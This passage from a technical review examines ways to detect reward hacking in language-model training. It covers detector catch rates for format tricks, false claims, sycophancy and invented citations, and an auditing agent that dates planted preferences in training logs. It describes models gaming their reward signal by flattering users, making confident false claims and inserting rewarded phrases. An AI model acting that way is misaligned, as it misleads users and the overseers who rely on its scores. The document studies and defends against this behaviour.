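The full system also contains two other detectors. One follows the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other looks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. To find the limits of the stress test, the researchers built 450 cases of gaming that did not depend on format. The table shows how many of each kind the detectors caught:

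| Kind of gaming | Stress test alone | Correlation with people alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format tricks | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test alone misses more than four-fifths of the cases where the content is at fault. This is expected because a judge that mistakes a false claim for a true one will give it a similar score whether it appears in a paragraph or a bullet point. The detector that catches most of these cases relies on human judgements.

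Akter and colleagues say that their system needs people only for an initial calibration with 100 samples and for occasional recalibration. But detecting a change in the correlation with people's scores requires new scores from people, and their experiments collected human labels at all ten checkpoints. The early warning they report came from the detector that tracks this correlation. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised the alarm at checkpoint 4, as the correlation fell from 0.84 towards 0.61, although the paper's protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarm during them. The results are therefore better evidence for collecting human labels throughout training than for doing without them.

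### An agent that reads the training log

An AI agent can also search the training log for habits that become more common as scores rise. Wang and colleagues tested this on runs they had produced with planted preferences in an environment called CHERRL. They compared the agent's estimate of when hacking began in each run with their own date.

Their auditing agent sees the training step, prompt, response, rubric and training score, but not the bonus for the planted feature or the score without that bonus. It can read samples, count words and phrases, write and run Python code, and record its hypotheses. In a typical successful audit, it compares responses from early and late in training and notices a suspicious habit, such as closing with "feel free". It then counts how often the habit appears at several checkpoints, finds where the count begins to rise and examines those steps more closely.

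The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps:

| Planted preference | Task | Reference start (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Set format | Following instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
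| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The set format accounts for 82 of the 120 steps, and even that estimate falls within the range that different thresholds produce. Audits of four of the runs cost about five cents each on average. General coding agents using Claude models also found hacking in every run, but with total errors of 269 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each sampled step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving one of them the training scores didn't help, which supports the view that an auditor has to compare responses across training.

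The agent is cheap enough to seem well worth running, but this test can't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a healthy run, where responses also change and scores also rise. All six runs contained hacking, and the test left out the two runs in which the policy never learned to earn the bonus. The planted preferences were also fairly easy to see in the text. A policy that learned to make false claims sound plausible might not produce any phrase that the agent could count.

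The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than at explaining it. In the health run with planted words, it described the problem as responses getting longer, although its evidence included the "feel free" pattern. In the run with blessings, it blamed padding in the form of comments about the response itself. A developer who relied on these explanations might fix the problem the agent named and leave the real one in place.

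The reference dates are also less reliable than an answer key because they depend on chosen thresholds and an AI judge's scores. Wang and colleagues call them an operational reference, not absolute truth. Five of the authors labelled 120 responses without knowing when in training each was produced. They agreed closely on whether the feature was visible, but they were not assessing whether the responses were good.

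The agent can find the habit in the log, but someone still has to judge whether it makes the responses better or worse. If patients really preferred answers that end with an invitation to ask more questions, the log would show the same spread of the phrase and the same rise in scores.

### Deciding where to spend the labels

These signals can still save money by helping the tester choose which checkpoints to label. Labelling 770 comparisons at each of 20 checkpoints takes 15,400 labels. If the log audit and the self-internalization gap both suggest that something changed around step 200, the tester could label only the initial policy, one checkpoint on each side of step 200 and the final checkpoint, which takes 3,080 labels. The tester should label the initial and final checkpoints whatever the signals show, because a false claim that the judge believes may not trigger any of the signals.

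Within a checkpoint, people should label some responses that no signal has flagged. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and people label 100 of the flagged responses and 100 of the rest. They find that 60 of the flagged responses are bad, and 10 of the others. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 35% of the checkpoint's responses are bad. Weighting each sample by the number of responses it represents gives

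0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

About three-quarters of the bad responses are ones that the detector did not flag.
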